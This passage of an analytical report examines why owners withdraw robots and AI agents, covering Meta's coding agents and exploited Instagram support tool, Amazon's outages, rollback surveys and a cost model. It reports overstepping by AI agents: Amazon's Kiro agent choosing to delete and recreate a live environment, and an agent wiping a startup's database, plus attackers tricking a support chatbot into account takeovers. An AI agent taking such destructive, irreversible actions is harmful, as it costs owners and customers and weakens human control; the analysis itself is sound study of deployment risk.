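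Neither factor was clearly decisive. If the agents had been able to do the work, Meta might have accepted an angry workforce, as it did with the May layoffs. It might also have made the November cuts and waited for the agents to improve if employees had been calm. In July, Zuckerberg still expected benefits within three to six months, or between October 2026 and January 2027. His assurance about layoffs covers only company-wide cuts in 2026, so Meta could return to parts of the plan.

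### The Instagram support tool

Meta's High Touch Support tool used AI to help people locked out of their Instagram accounts. It could start a password reset, but the system did not adequately check that the person asking owned the account. Attackers used the tool to take over accounts, including those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora, according to SecurityWeek. The attack didn't work on accounts with two-factor authentication.

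The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May, so attackers may have had more than six weeks. Many reports place the attack in June, when Meta disclosed its scale. The notices list 20,225 people as affected, but the true number may be lower because Meta's count could include some owners who were recovering their own accounts.

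Meta switched off the support tool on the day it discovered the attack, according to its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. It also cancelled the password reset links the tool had sent through the faulty route, and required the owners of affected accounts to prove their identity. Meta was reviewing similar account recovery systems on its other platforms, but reported no wider shutdown in the letter. The company said it would repair the identity check before relaunching the tool, so it intended the rollback to be temporary and the tool to return with narrower permissions.

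Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate part of the code, whereas this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* describes hackers tricking a chatbot. If Meta is right, a more capable language model might not have prevented the attack, because the check that failed was in ordinary software. But Meta had connected the tool to account recovery without making sure the check worked. A human support worker relying on the same check could also have sent a reset link to the wrong person, though a team of them would probably have noticed a problem well before sending 20,000 links.

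Orosz lists the incident as one result of Meta's layoffs and reassignments. But the attack began 33 days before the layoffs, so they are unlikely to have caused it. They might have delayed its discovery, but only during the last 11 days. Earlier reassignments could have contributed if they moved people off account security, but there is no public evidence that they did.

### Amazon's outages

In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, let a coding agent called Kiro directly change a system that customers use to explore their costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

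Amazon blamed user error. This is partly right, since the engineers had given Kiro enough freedom to cause the interruption. But if the report is accurate, Kiro also made a bad choice. Better judgment by Kiro or tighter permissions could have prevented the interruption, so an explanation that blames only the agent or only the engineers is incomplete.

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. During the worst, which lasted about six hours, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices and account details, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

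Amazon says that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki page. Amazon says its systems then allowed the mistake to have a wider effect than it should have. The company describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own account that the bad advice came from an AI tool.

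An internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. The deletion could have hidden an embarrassing fact or corrected a mistake. The document and Amazon's statement don't necessarily conflict, because the document covered several months and the statement covered about a week.

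Amazon's statement also doesn't say which incident involved the bad advice. The website OpenClawAI reports that it was separate from the six-hour outage, which Amazon attributed to an erroneous software deployment. According to the site, an incident involving Amazon's AI coding tool Q on 2 March lost 120,000 orders, and an undocumented change unrelated to AI lost 6.3 million three days later. If those figures are right, the incident involving AI accounted for about 2% of the orders lost across both. OpenClawAI is a weak source, but its account is consistent with Amazon's claim that only one incident involved AI.

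### Amazon's disputed review rule

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for Amazon's retail technology. In it, he reportedly told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Some later commentary, including Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, treats the rule as fact.

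Amazon does seem to have added some review. Treadwell wrote that the company would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site, according to CNBC reporting cited by Roytburg. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them. If that rule covered every change to those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI, Amazon's denial could be literally true. Treadwell may also have proposed a rule for AI-assisted changes that the company never adopted.

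In December, a reviewer could have stopped Kiro's deletion before it happened. In March, a person already stood between the AI tool and the website, and followed the tool's bad advice. A second engineer would have helped only if they knew the wiki page was out of date or checked the advice against another source. Senior engineers are a good choice for this review because they are more likely to remember how a system has changed. Amazon also says it updated its internal guidance, which could prevent the same bad advice.

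### Why the companies added review more readily than they removed agents

| System | Response | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's coding agents | Cancelled the second wave of layoffs and let some engineers return to their teams | Revised staffing plan |
| Instagram support tool | Switched it off, with a relaunch planned after repairing the identity check | Temporary removal, then narrower permissions |
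| AI tools for Amazon's retail engineers | Updated guidance and reportedly required two reviews for critical systems | Added review |

A coding agent does many tasks, and only a few of them can take down a website. Removing the agent means losing its benefits on all of them, so the owner can instead require review only for the dangerous ones.

In an invented example, an agent saves $120 on each code change, and 50 of every 1,000 changes affect critical systems. The agent causes one extra failure per 1,000 changes, whether or not they affect critical systems. A failure costs an average of $500,000 on a critical system and $5,000 elsewhere. Each review costs $50 and catches 90% of these failures.

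| Policy | Net saving per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|
| Remove the agent everywhere | $0 |
| Review every change | $67,025 |
| Review nothing | $90,250 |
| Remove the agent from critical systems only | $109,250 |
| Review changes to critical systems only | $110,250 |

Removing the agent everywhere is the worst choice, even though the agent causes expensive failures. Reviewing everything is worse than reviewing nothing, because most of the reviews protect against only small losses. The best choice is to review only the changes to critical systems, which resembles Amazon's reported reset. But this beats removing the agent from those systems by only $1,000, and removal is better if reviewers catch less than 86% of the failures.

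Review was also easy to introduce. Engineers at software companies commonly check each other's code before release, so requiring a second approval is a small change. Removing the agents would have required more human labor, and both companies had just cut staff. Roytburg reports that Amazon laid off about 30,000 corporate workers between October 2025 and January 2026.

The Instagram tool was different because attackers were exploiting it. An accidental failure may happen once in a thousand tasks, but attackers who find a weakness can exploit it as often as they like. The share of unnoticed failures, *e* in the cost condition, can therefore rise suddenly without any change in the tool. Having employees check every request would have taken time to organize and removed much of the point of automating account recovery. Meta could stop the attack immediately by switching off one tool, without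 losing the benefits of its other agents.

The companies also had commercial reasons to keep their agents. Amazon sells Kiro by subscription and had set a goal for 80% of its developers to use it every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Banning it internally after an outage would have been awkward to explain to customers. Meta planned to spend at least $130 billion on AI chips and other infrastructure in 2026, and its investors were already asking what they were getting for the money.

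Finally, companies can underestimate the cost of review. A company quickly notices the lost output when it removes an agent, but the cost of extra review is harder to see because it is spread across the working days of senior engineers whose salaries the company already pays. If 500 senior engineers each spend four more hours a week checking changes, the company loses the equivalent of 50 full-time engineers.

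## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Six of the eight cases are withdrawals. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank changed their staffing plans and kept their software. At Meta and Amazon, the Instagram support tool was the only clear removal. The evidence column shows how well public sources support the deciding cause, since nobody seriously disputes that the removals happened.

| Case and task | Time in service | Stated reason | Likely deciding cause | Evidence for the cause | What the owner kept |
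|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henn-na: hotel service | Up to 3.5 years | Robots unneeded or annoying in some places | Poor fit with guests' needs, varying by robot | Moderate; mostly one newspaper report | Robot receptionists, luggage arm |
| Walmart: shelf scanning | About 3 years | None in public | Better substitute (staff picking online orders) | Moderate | Floor scrubbers, scanning at Sam's Club |
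| Security robots: patrols | One to ten months in San Antonio, Salem and Dublin | Unmet needs, no funds or public anger | Unproven benefit in Dublin, public rejection in San Francisco | Weak for Dublin, stronger for San Francisco | Nothing in Dublin; New York later brought back Spot |
| Amazon Fresh: cashierless checkout | About 4 years in large stores | Shoppers wanted a running total | Running cost in large stores | Moderate | Small shops, sales to other retailers |
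| Cruise: robotaxis | 16 months of paid rides | Public trust, then cost and competition | Lost permission in 2023, cost of continuing in 2024 | Strong for 2023, moderate for 2024 | Technology for driver assistance |
| McDonald's and IBM: taking orders | Over 2 years | No detailed reason | Poor accuracy | Weak; one broker's estimate | Plans for voice ordering |
| Klarna and Commonwealth Bank: customer service | Still running | Lower quality; a poor assessment of staffing | Overestimated labor saving (no withdrawal) | Moderate | The AI systems |
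| Meta and Amazon: coding and account support | Coding agents still running | Faulty identity check (Instagram tool) | Attackers exploiting that fault | Strong | Coding agents; Instagram tool due to return |

### Common causes and deciding causes

Every case involved extra human work. Hotel staff recharged robots, a police officer escorted one through a subway station, and engineers now check code that agents write. But even if the amount of work had matched the plan, most owners would probably have made the same decision. Walmart's pickers would still have reported missing products, the San Francisco animal shelter would still have received threats, and California would still have suspended Cruise's permits.

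Amazon's grocery stores are the main possible exception. Cheaper review of uncertain purchases might have made the system worth keeping, but outsiders don't know what the review cost. At Henn-na, less upkeep might have kept the dancing robots in use, but it would not have helped the luggage robots reach more rooms.

Human help is also common among systems still in use, such as Waymo's robotaxis, so its presence can't explain why some deployments ended. The amount of help might explain it, but owners rarely publish that figure.

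The decisive causes varied more. Walmart found a substitute for its robots, and Cruise lost permission to operate. In Amazon's supermarkets and at Henn-na, part of the problem was that the system did something customers didn't want or wanted done differently.

Unproven benefit and high running cost are separate causes of withdrawal. Dublin's robot may have been good value, but the city had no way to tell. A spokeswoman told Vugrincic that the pilot was a way to see whether such tools "could add value". Knutsson reports that the city collected so few measurements because the pilot was meant to test the robot before any expansion, which is a strange reason because measurements are most useful during a test.

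Causes were also mixed in the 61 cancelled government systems that Redden and colleagues collected. The most common factor was doubt about whether the system did what it was designed to do, which contributed to 31 cancellations. Civil society criticism or protest contributed to 26, and critical media investigations to 24. More than half of the cancellations of systems already in use involved critical media coverage, and more than half followed a government review or legal challenge. These proportions may not apply to companies, which don't answer to courts and voters in the same ways as governments.

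### Whether brittleness was ever enough

McDonald's is the closest case to a withdrawal caused by poor performance alone. But its IBM system's accuracy was in the low 80% range, so it probably struggled with ordinary orders as well as unusual ones, and brittleness wasn't its only problem. Taco Bell expanded a system that made similar mistakes, so mistakes alone don't force a chain to withdraw one. The San Antonio airport's robot is another candidate, but reading badges was a basic part of its job, and the airport let a trial lapse instead of withdrawing an established system.

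Cruise is the best example of brittleness in the strict sense. If the car had stayed still after hitting the pedestrian instead of dragging them, California would have had no reason to suspend the company's permits that month, so brittleness passes the test for a deciding cause. Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging may pass it too, because prompt disclosure might have led to a milder penalty. Brittleness was therefore necessary for the suspension but perhaps not sufficient. Cruise repaired the fault within about a month, but the repair did not bring the service back.

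None of the eight cases clearly shows brittleness alone ending a deployment, but brittleness can still do harm. An owner can often keep a brittle system running by paying people to step in when it fails, and the problem then appears in the accounts as a cost. The most brittle systems also probably fail in trials, so a collection of systems that reached real users will contain few of them.

### Broad roles and narrow ones

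Owners often abandon a system's broad role and keep a narrower one. Amazon kept cashierless checkout in small shops, GM moved Cruise's technology into driver assistance, and New York's police brought back Spot only for places too dangerous for people. At one Henn-na branch in Tokyo, holograms of samurai, dinosaurs and ninjas greet guests at an unstaffed reception, according to Tokyo Updates' *Travel Tech Tokyo*. Holograms have no joints or batteries, so the hotel gets the novelty with much less upkeep.

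Brittleness helps explain the pattern, because a system with a smaller job encounters fewer unexpected situations. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor, told 404 Media that AI decision systems do well in narrow circumstances but can perform "miserably" outside the data they were trained on.

Part of the pattern is true by definition, because a partial withdrawal always leaves the system with less to do. The kinds of jobs that survive are more informative. Some had easier inputs, since a stadium stand sells fewer kinds of product than a supermarket. Others had results that someone could verify. A city can check a sample of the broken sidewalks a Daxbot reports, which it can't do for crimes a robot deterred. Sam's Club kept shelf scanning at a lower cost by mounting it on a scrubber whose cleaning already justified most of the expense.

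There are several exceptions:

- McDonald's is testing a new system in the same broad role, and Taco Bell expanded its system after publicly doubting it.
- Waymo is expanding the kind of service that GM abandoned.
- The grocery chain Schnucks put robots that only scan shelves in all its stores.
- Dublin returned its robot and kept no smaller job for it.
- Knightscope broadened its business by adding human guards. Its chief executive told 404 Media that "Technology cannot do everything — and neither can people".

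Owners often narrow a system's role after a setback, but this is weak evidence that the broader role is impossible. A later system, or an owner with different costs, may succeed in it.

A product can also survive in the same role by changing customers. Johnson and colleagues give the example of PredPol, which sold software for predicting crime. After Palo Alto and other cities dropped the software, public records showed that the company still had contracts with dozens of others. The company renamed itself Geolitica one month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software.

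### Why the human work goes uncounted

Companies sometimes hide the people who keep a robot working. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) did more than 120 hours of fieldwork over two weeks in two districts of Seoul, where they walked alongside delivery robots. They interviewed the robots' operators, staff and owners at 15 businesses, and more than 30 people who regularly shared the streets with the robots, such as couriers and building managers.

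Operators in casual clothes and face masks followed the robots, carrying controllers to adjust their routes and speed. While customers collected their orders, the operators hid in nearby buildings and came out only if someone had trouble. Each morning, they manually drove the robots to their waiting places. Meanwhile, large signs at the docking stations advertised "autonomous driving". Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy", a performance of self-sufficiency that depends on people the audience doesn't see. Henn-na had a simpler version. In NHPR's *This Time Humans Triumph Over Robots As They Take Back Hotel Jobs* (2019), a reporter recalled that an employee came out from behind a curtain to copy passports for the robot dinosaurs.

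Shop staff did another part of the work. A human courier would walk in and collect an order, but employees had to carry it outside to the robot, load it and confirm the delivery in a separate app. They split large orders between several robots. If they were slow to open the lid, the app kept beeping and they got an automated call. Some shops stopped accepting robot orders at busy times. One owner, who had joined mainly for the publicity, said it cost nothing, which may be because the employees doing the extra work were already on the payroll.

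Cheon and Shin did not measure how long these tasks took, so their study can't show whether robot delivery needed more labor than courier delivery. Both districts were government-supported test areas, where companies might supervise robots more closely than usual. One manager said that when he saw a young man following a robot, he knew it was a test day, which suggests that some robots traveled without a follower.

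Regulators could require operators to publish intervention rates. This would help reveal the workers who follow the robots, but a rate that counts only rescues would miss the shop staff, who load every order even when nothing goes wrong.

Researchers also describe this work inconsistently, which makes it hard to count. In *Designing for Robot Wranglers*, Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues (2026) narrowed 1,467 search records to 36 research papers and reviewed how they used "robot wrangling", a loose term for looking after robots. Depending on the paper, wrangling meant holding a safety rope, charging the robot, steering it from a distance, explaining it to visitors or cleaning up after it.

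Only four of the 36 papers included troubleshooting, and only two described people who had taken on the role without being assigned it. Porfirio and colleagues suspect that troubleshooting is more common, based on their own experience with robots. Their search would also have missed papers that used another name for the work, such as "robot handling".

Their own experience also shows how much work can happen while a robot isn't performing. At a university fundraising event, a team member controlled a humanoid robot on stage for four and a half minutes. Rehearsing its gestures, coordinating with the organizers and building a safeguard to keep it from rolling off the stage took about ten hours, so timing only the performance would have missed more than 99% of the work. This is an extreme example, because the preparation for a robot that repeats the same job every day can be spread over thousands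 of tasks.

Work can also continue after a failure. When a help desk robot froze with its arms still moving, a team member reset it, but finding and fixing the bug took several more days. In the cost condition, *r·h* covers the reset. The preparation and the later debugging belong in *m*, the machine's cost per task. An owner who records only interventions will leave both out.

### Rejection by staff and managers

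People other than customers can also reject a robot. Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues (2025) tried to place a multilingual talking robot in a university's student services center and at a Scottish charity for refugees and migrants, as they describe in *Into the Wild*.

The university's managers had agreed to host the robot from January 2024. Shortly before it was due to arrive, new managers took over and cancelled the agreement. The researchers spent several months rebuilding the relationship, showing the staff videos and every dialogue the robot might use, before they could run their study.

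The charity's staff at first said no to the robot because they had not seen it working and couldn't imagine how their drop-in service would run with it in the room. A live demonstration improved their opinion, but they asked the researchers to put the robot in a lounge instead. One manager suggested that it could enroll refugees in English courses. That plan failed because the staff were reluctant to give the robot access to their database and the colleges didn't cooperate. By the time the robot started, its role had narrowed to explaining how to use a bicycle rental service.

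These refusals came before launch, so they aren't withdrawals, and they come from one research team's account of two sites. But they show that people can reject a robot before it has made a mistake or annoyed a customer. They also show how much can depend on who is in charge. Chili's halted its robot waiter two months after a new chief executive started, and New York brought back Spot under a new mayor. A new leader has less reason to defend a predecessor's decision, though Chili's also had evidence that its robot was too slow.

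Workers have stronger reasons to object when their jobs are at stake. 404 Media reports that Hyundai's push to put humanoid robots in car factories has led to rolling strikes at its Korean plants. At Commonwealth Bank, the union fought the redundancies, and at Meta, many employees objected to layoffs and to software that tracked them for AI training. The disputes at the bank and Meta were mainly about how managers treated staff, so managers could make concessions without removing the AI systems.

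### Differences that affected the outcome

Who was harmed affected who decided whether to withdraw the system. Hotel guests and shoppers can go elsewhere, so the owner decides whether the lost business justifies a change. The woman under the Cruise car had not chosen to use a robotaxi, and a regulator soon took over the decision. It took only three weeks because it had issued the permits and could suspend them immediately. By contrast, Johnson and colleagues found that ending an algorithm's use through the courts or existing regulations often took years.

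People also have to know that a system exists before they can object to it, and a security robot is easy to notice. Johnson and colleagues found that algorithms in consumer products were abandoned faster than those that organizations used to make decisions about people who might be unaware of them.

It is easier to decide whether to withdraw a system when its failures are visible. San Antonio's airport needed a month to see that its robot couldn't read badges reliably, while Dublin still had little idea after almost ten months whether its robot deterred crime. Hidden failures can also last longer. Attackers may have used Meta's Instagram tool for six weeks before the company noticed.

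Whether the operator built or rented the system seems to affect what happens after it is withdrawn. Dublin could send its robot back to Knightscope, and Walmart could stop working with Bossa Nova, leaving the suppliers to find other customers. Amazon and GM had spent years developing their own systems, so they had more reason to find another use for the technology. A supplier can also hide costs from a buyer, as Presto did by paying remote workers to enter restaurant orders. A company that runs its own system pays those workers itself, although the managers who decide to keep the system may not see that cost.

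Some systems are much easier to remove than others. At a drive-through, an employee can put on a headset and take the next order. Johnson and colleagues found that owners dropped stand-alone products such as chatbots more easily than algorithms that other processes depended on. When courts struck down algorithms that allocated care, officials had to rush to create a replacement process, for example by training human assessors.

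This difference can make withdrawals a misleading measure of quality. A company may remove a mediocre chatbot in an afternoon but keep a worse system for years because replacing it would disrupt everything that depends on it. Switching off a system also doesn't undo the harm it has caused. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners did not revisit the decisions their abandoned algorithms had made, such as rejecting a job applicant.

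### How far to trust press reports

Many of these explanations come from press reports, and people can make a decision sound neater afterwards than it was. Das (2020), in *Walmart Reportedly Cancels Program To Deploy Shelf-Scanning Robots*, lists three reasons why Walmart withdrew its robots, and Fox Business' *Walmart abandons shelf-scanning robots, lets humans do work* gives a similar explanation. Both rely on the same Wall Street Journal article and its unnamed sources, so they aren't independent evidence.

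Retelling can also change the facts. Popular Science's *Robot-run hotels are here, but guests have mixed reviews* quotes *The Economist* as saying that Henn-na's robots forced it to increase staffing. The Journal had reported more overtime rather than more staff. According to PTS's *Japan 'Strange Hotel' Entertains Guests with Robot Staff*, the first hotel needed 30 people when it opened, but by the time the second opened, each had only seven. If so, some of the overtime may have come from cutting staff too far.

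Owners' actions are usually better evidence than anyone's statements about them. Bossa Nova's founder, Sarjoun Skaff, said in 2020 that its technology had "excelled" in more than 500 stores, according to Fierce Sensors' *Walmart fires store robots, but Bossa Nova remains bullish*. Four years later he said that human pickers had out-competed it. The two statements are consistent, but neither blames his robots. Walmart's decision to expand scanning at Sam's Club is more informative because it cost money.

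An explanation also deserves more confidence if it fits facts it wasn't designed to explain. The explanation that pickers replaced Walmart's scanners fits the fact that Schnucks, a much smaller chain, kept its scanners. But one chain is weak evidence, and Schnucks may have had other reasons.

Some conclusions would hold even if the reported cause of a withdrawal were wrong. If pickers made little difference at Walmart, the most likely alternative is that the robots had never clearly increased sales, so the cause would be unproven benefit rather than brittleness. If shoppers' desire for a running total mattered more than cost in Amazon's decision, the deciding cause would be poor fit rather than running cost. But six withdrawals are too few to rank causes by how common they are, because reclassifying one would change a cause's share by about 17 percentage points.

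## Which failures to expect from LLM agents

The most widely quoted figure for rollbacks of AI agents comes from Sinch, which sells communications services to businesses and surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries in early 2026. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that 74% of companies that had launched an agent to communicate with customers had rolled back or shut down at least one because of a "governance failure". The figure was 81% among companies that described their safeguards as fully mature.

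The leading cause was exposure of customers' data, at 31%, followed by hallucination (a confident false answer) or a risk to the brand, at 22%. Another 16% cited being unable to work out what had gone wrong, and 6% gave other reasons. These figures add up to roughly the 74% of companies that had a rollback, so they are shares of all the companies asked. Data exposure accounted for about 42% of the rollbacks.

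### What the surveys measure

The 74% is not a failure rate for agents, because a company counts if it has rolled back a single one. Suppose each company has launched *n* agents, and each agent has the same independent chance *p* of a rollback. The share of companies with at least one rollback is then

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For this to equal 74%, companies with two agents would have to roll back 49% of them, but companies with ten would have to roll back only 13%.

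Sinch also asked whether a company had "ever" rolled back an agent, so an agent that was offline for an afternoon counted the same as one the company abandoned. Sinch (2026) reports that 98% of companies were increasing their investment in AI communications that year, which suggests that few were giving up. Many of the systems may not have been LLM agents, since ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports that chatbots and email replies were the most common uses.

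In its report, Sinch applies the 74% rollback figure to companies that had launched an agent, but in its press release it applies the figure to all enterprises. The survey found that 62% of companies had an agent running. If the 74% covers only that group, 46% of all the companies surveyed have had a rollback. If it covers every company surveyed, at least 12% have launched an agent and now have none running, which would be the survey's closest figure to a withdrawal rate.

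Survey respondents could choose only governance failures as causes, so a company that dropped an agent because it cost too much or because customers avoided it couldn't report that. The survey therefore can't show whether cost and customer avoidance matter less for agents than they did for robots.

Sinch explains the 81% by arguing that companies with mature safeguards notice failures that others miss. This is plausible, but there are at least two other explanations. A company may have built its safeguards because an agent had already failed, or companies with mature safeguards may have more agents. If each agent has a 13% chance of a rollback, going from ten agents to about 12 raises a company's chance of at least one rollback from 74% to 81%. In financial services, Sinch found that each step up in maturity made a company twice as likely to be at the most advanced stage of deployment. But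 that industry's rollback rate was only 69%, so more deployment doesn't always produce more rollbacks.

Sinch has a commercial interest in the results. It blames many of the problems on communications infrastructure, which it sells, and its press release notes that 86% of companies have considered or are considering new providers. Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) states that an independent panel supplied the respondents and that Sinch did not direct the findings. This reduces the risk of a biased sample, but a survey question could still leave out other causes.

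Another survey found a much lower figure. *AI Rollback* (ANI, 2026) reports that the company CambrianEdge.ai questioned 775 professionals at 104 organizations and found that 18%, or about 19 organizations, had rolled back or abandoned AI initiatives "entirely". If the organizations were a random sample, the true figure could be from about 12% to 27%, so chance doesn't explain the gap between the surveys.

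The two surveys covered different respondents and counted different events. Sinch surveyed companies with at least 1,000 employees and counted any rollback of any customer agent. CambrianEdge.ai included startups, law firms and schools, and seems to have counted only AI projects that an organization gave up completely. The underlying rates may be the same. If 13% of agents end in a rollback, between 13% and 24% of organizations with one or two agents each would report at least one.

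Forecasts have the same problem of definition. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Sinch's 74% doesn't confirm this, since Gartner was predicting cancellations, including of projects that never reached users. Nobody has a full list of such projects, so the forecast will be hard to check even after 2027. Gartner's reasons are more useful than its number, because two of the three, cost and unclear value, also ended robot deployments. Sinch's question didn't offer either as an option.

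Gartner analyst Greg Carlucci told Customer Experience Dive that the rollbacks are almost a positive sign, because companies discover some problems only when customers use the tool. That is reasonable for a clumsy answer about opening hours, but less reassuring for the leading cause in the survey, because a company can't take back personal data it has shown to a stranger.

### How the cost condition changes

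The causes of withdrawal that applied to robots also apply to agents, but with different weights.

| Term in the cost condition | Change from robots to LLM agents | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *m*, machine cost per task | Mostly shrinks | No hardware to install or repair |
| *r*, share of tasks needing help | Carries over | Long tasks give errors more chances |
| *h*, cost of each rescue | Often shrinks | People can help from anywhere |
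| *e*, share of unnoticed failures | Grows | A wrong result can look finished |
| *L*, average loss from each | Grows with the agent's permissions | Agents can reach data, money and accounts |
| *d*, business lost per task | Carries over | Some people refuse to deal with a machine |
| *b*, cost of the best alternative | Falls faster | A newer model may do the same job for less |

LLM agents avoid some common reasons for withdrawal because they need less hardware. They have no joints to wear out and don't need ceiling cameras. Companies usually pay for a language model by the token, a short piece of text, so an agent's computing cost per task stays about the same when trade falls, whereas a robot on a fixed lease costs more per task.

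However, an agent still has fixed costs. ITPro reports that 84% of the AI engineering teams in Sinch's survey spent at least half their time on safety infrastructure. Those engineers' salaries add much more to the cost of each conversation at a company that handles a few thousand than at one that handles millions. Small deployments may therefore fail because they cost too much to run, even when each additional conversation costs little.

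#### Errors over many steps

An agent's intervention rate depends heavily on the length of its tasks. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Fortune (2026) that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes "chaotic" over 20 steps. Errors add up, as they do in long drive-through orders, and if they are independent, the agent finishes only 36% of such tasks correctly.

That calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that can notice and repair its own mistakes. If it repairs half of them, it gets 60% of the tasks right, and if it repairs nine in ten, it gets 90% right. Recovery may therefore matter as much as accuracy. Most of the robots couldn't recover on their own. Henn-na's luggage carriers, for example, stayed stuck until somebody came.

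*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models' recovery and several other abilities on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated computer-parts shop. The models had tools for searching orders, products and support tickets. In December 2025 the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. That figure is now out of date, but the pattern of failures is still informative. Weaker models put information in the wrong search field or skipped a step, while stronger ones used the tools correctly but missed what the information implied.

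In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards made by "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database listed as "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with the space, found nothing, and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched another way.

The wrong answers in that task would have been hard for the customer to detect, because a polite message that a product is unavailable looks like normal service. A robot stuck in a doorway obviously needs help. This kind of brittleness usually adds to *r* with a robot, but is more likely to add to *e* with an agent.

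Companies have limited the damage by keeping tasks short. A 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, cited by Ritchie and colleagues, found that 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. As models improve, companies will probably allow longer runs, so the number of interventions per task may stay about the same even though agents make fewer mistakes per step.

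#### Security and shared faults

Attacking a robot usually means going to where it is. The person who smeared barbecue sauce on the San Francisco animal shelter's robot disabled at most one machine. An attacker who finds a weakness in an agent can exploit it from anywhere and repeat the attack thousands of times, as happened with Meta's Instagram support tool. Agents are also more attractive targets because they often have access to customers' records. So it is plausible that data exposure would top Sinch's list even if Sinch had nothing to sell.

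A fault in an agent also tends to affect every copy at once. Suppose a company handles 10,000 cases a day and 1% go wrong on average. If employees make the errors independently, there will be between about 80 and 120 bad cases on 19 days out of 20. If one agent handles every case, and a faulty update makes it get them all wrong on one day in 100, there will be 10,000 bad cases that day and none on the other 99. The average is the same, so the two are equal under the cost condition. But a support team that can fix 100 cases a day would need 100 days to clear 10,000.

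Robots share software, as agents do, which is why Cruise had to recall 950 driving systems after one accident. But each Cruise car had to meet an unusual situation on the road before the fault did harm, while a faulty update to an agent can affect the next customer. Many companies also build on the same few language models, so one fault could affect businesses that have no other connection.

An agent's failure can also weaken its fallback, the human support team, by giving the team its heaviest workload just as the agent stops. In Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), 32% of North American respondents named a longer support queue as the biggest effect of an agent's failure, second to brand damage at 38%.

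#### Actions that nobody can undo

Many of an agent's mistakes are easier to reverse than a robot's. A company can restore a file from a backup or refund a payment, while Cruise could not undo an injury. The danger comes from the minority of actions that cannot be reversed, such as sending private data to the wrong person or deleting the only copy of a database.

Speed makes these failures worse. A Knightscope robot moves at walking pace, so a bystander has time to get out of its way. ITPro reports that an agent wiped a startup's database in nine seconds. That is hardly long enough for a person to read an alert and decide what to do, so being able to switch the agent off is little help against such actions.

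#### Customers and other people

LLM agents will also face customer rejection, but the people who object may not be the agents' users. When an agent phones a restaurant or an insurer, the person who answers never chose to use it. People living near security robots hadn't chosen them either, but they could only complain, whereas someone who answers the phone can end the task by hanging up.

Lawmakers are also giving customers ways to avoid agents. From 1 January 2027, a customer in California who asks for a person must get one within 15 minutes, or a callback, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, adds that a company can instead schedule the conversation within one business day. Companies can still use agents, but the law sets a minimum level of human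 staffing. Companies that had planned to keep almost no human staff will save less than they expected and will have more people available when the agent fails.

### The people behind personal agents

Personal agents, which run errands for individual users, already depend on hidden human work. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, which can shop, book travel and phone American businesses. Within two weeks Meta was testing the use of contractors to quietly place some of the calls, according to *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse* (Paul, 2026).

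Meta turned on human callers for half of its employees, partly because businesses refused to talk to its software. An employee who asked Muse to call his insurer said the insurer kept hanging up when it heard an AI. A Meta vice president wrote that tests suggested human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%, but she didn't give the rate without them.

The human callers also caused problems. Employees worried that contractors might receive users' private information. One employee read a transcript in which a contractor had made a racist reference while negotiating the employee's internet bill. The vice president said it was "a miss" to start the test without proper disclosure, and that Meta had "rolled back this feature" for now. So Meta removed the human callers and kept the agent, which is the opposite of the usual story about failed automation.

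*Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) quotes an internal message warning of coverage saying "their AI is not good enough so they still need humans". A decade earlier, Meta, then called Facebook, had tested a digital assistant called M, and media reports later estimated that people did about 70% of its tasks. Language models improved enormously between the two products, yet Meta again considered using people for phone calls, possibly because a better model can't keep strangers from hanging up.

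Smaller companies use people more openly. Three startups, Dazzle AI, Duckbill and Wajo AI, pass some tasks to human contractors, according to a late 2026 CNBC report cited in InternetUA's Ukrainian version, *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент* (2026). Bdnews24 (2026) published a similar account in Bengali. Marissa Mayer, who runs Dazzle, described a customer who was replacing a roof, a broken window and a glass tabletop at once. The agent confused the two pieces of glass and tried to work out whether the tabletop would fit in the window. A person sorted it out in seconds. Mayer said the agent would have used a ridiculous number of tokens and might never have found a good answer.

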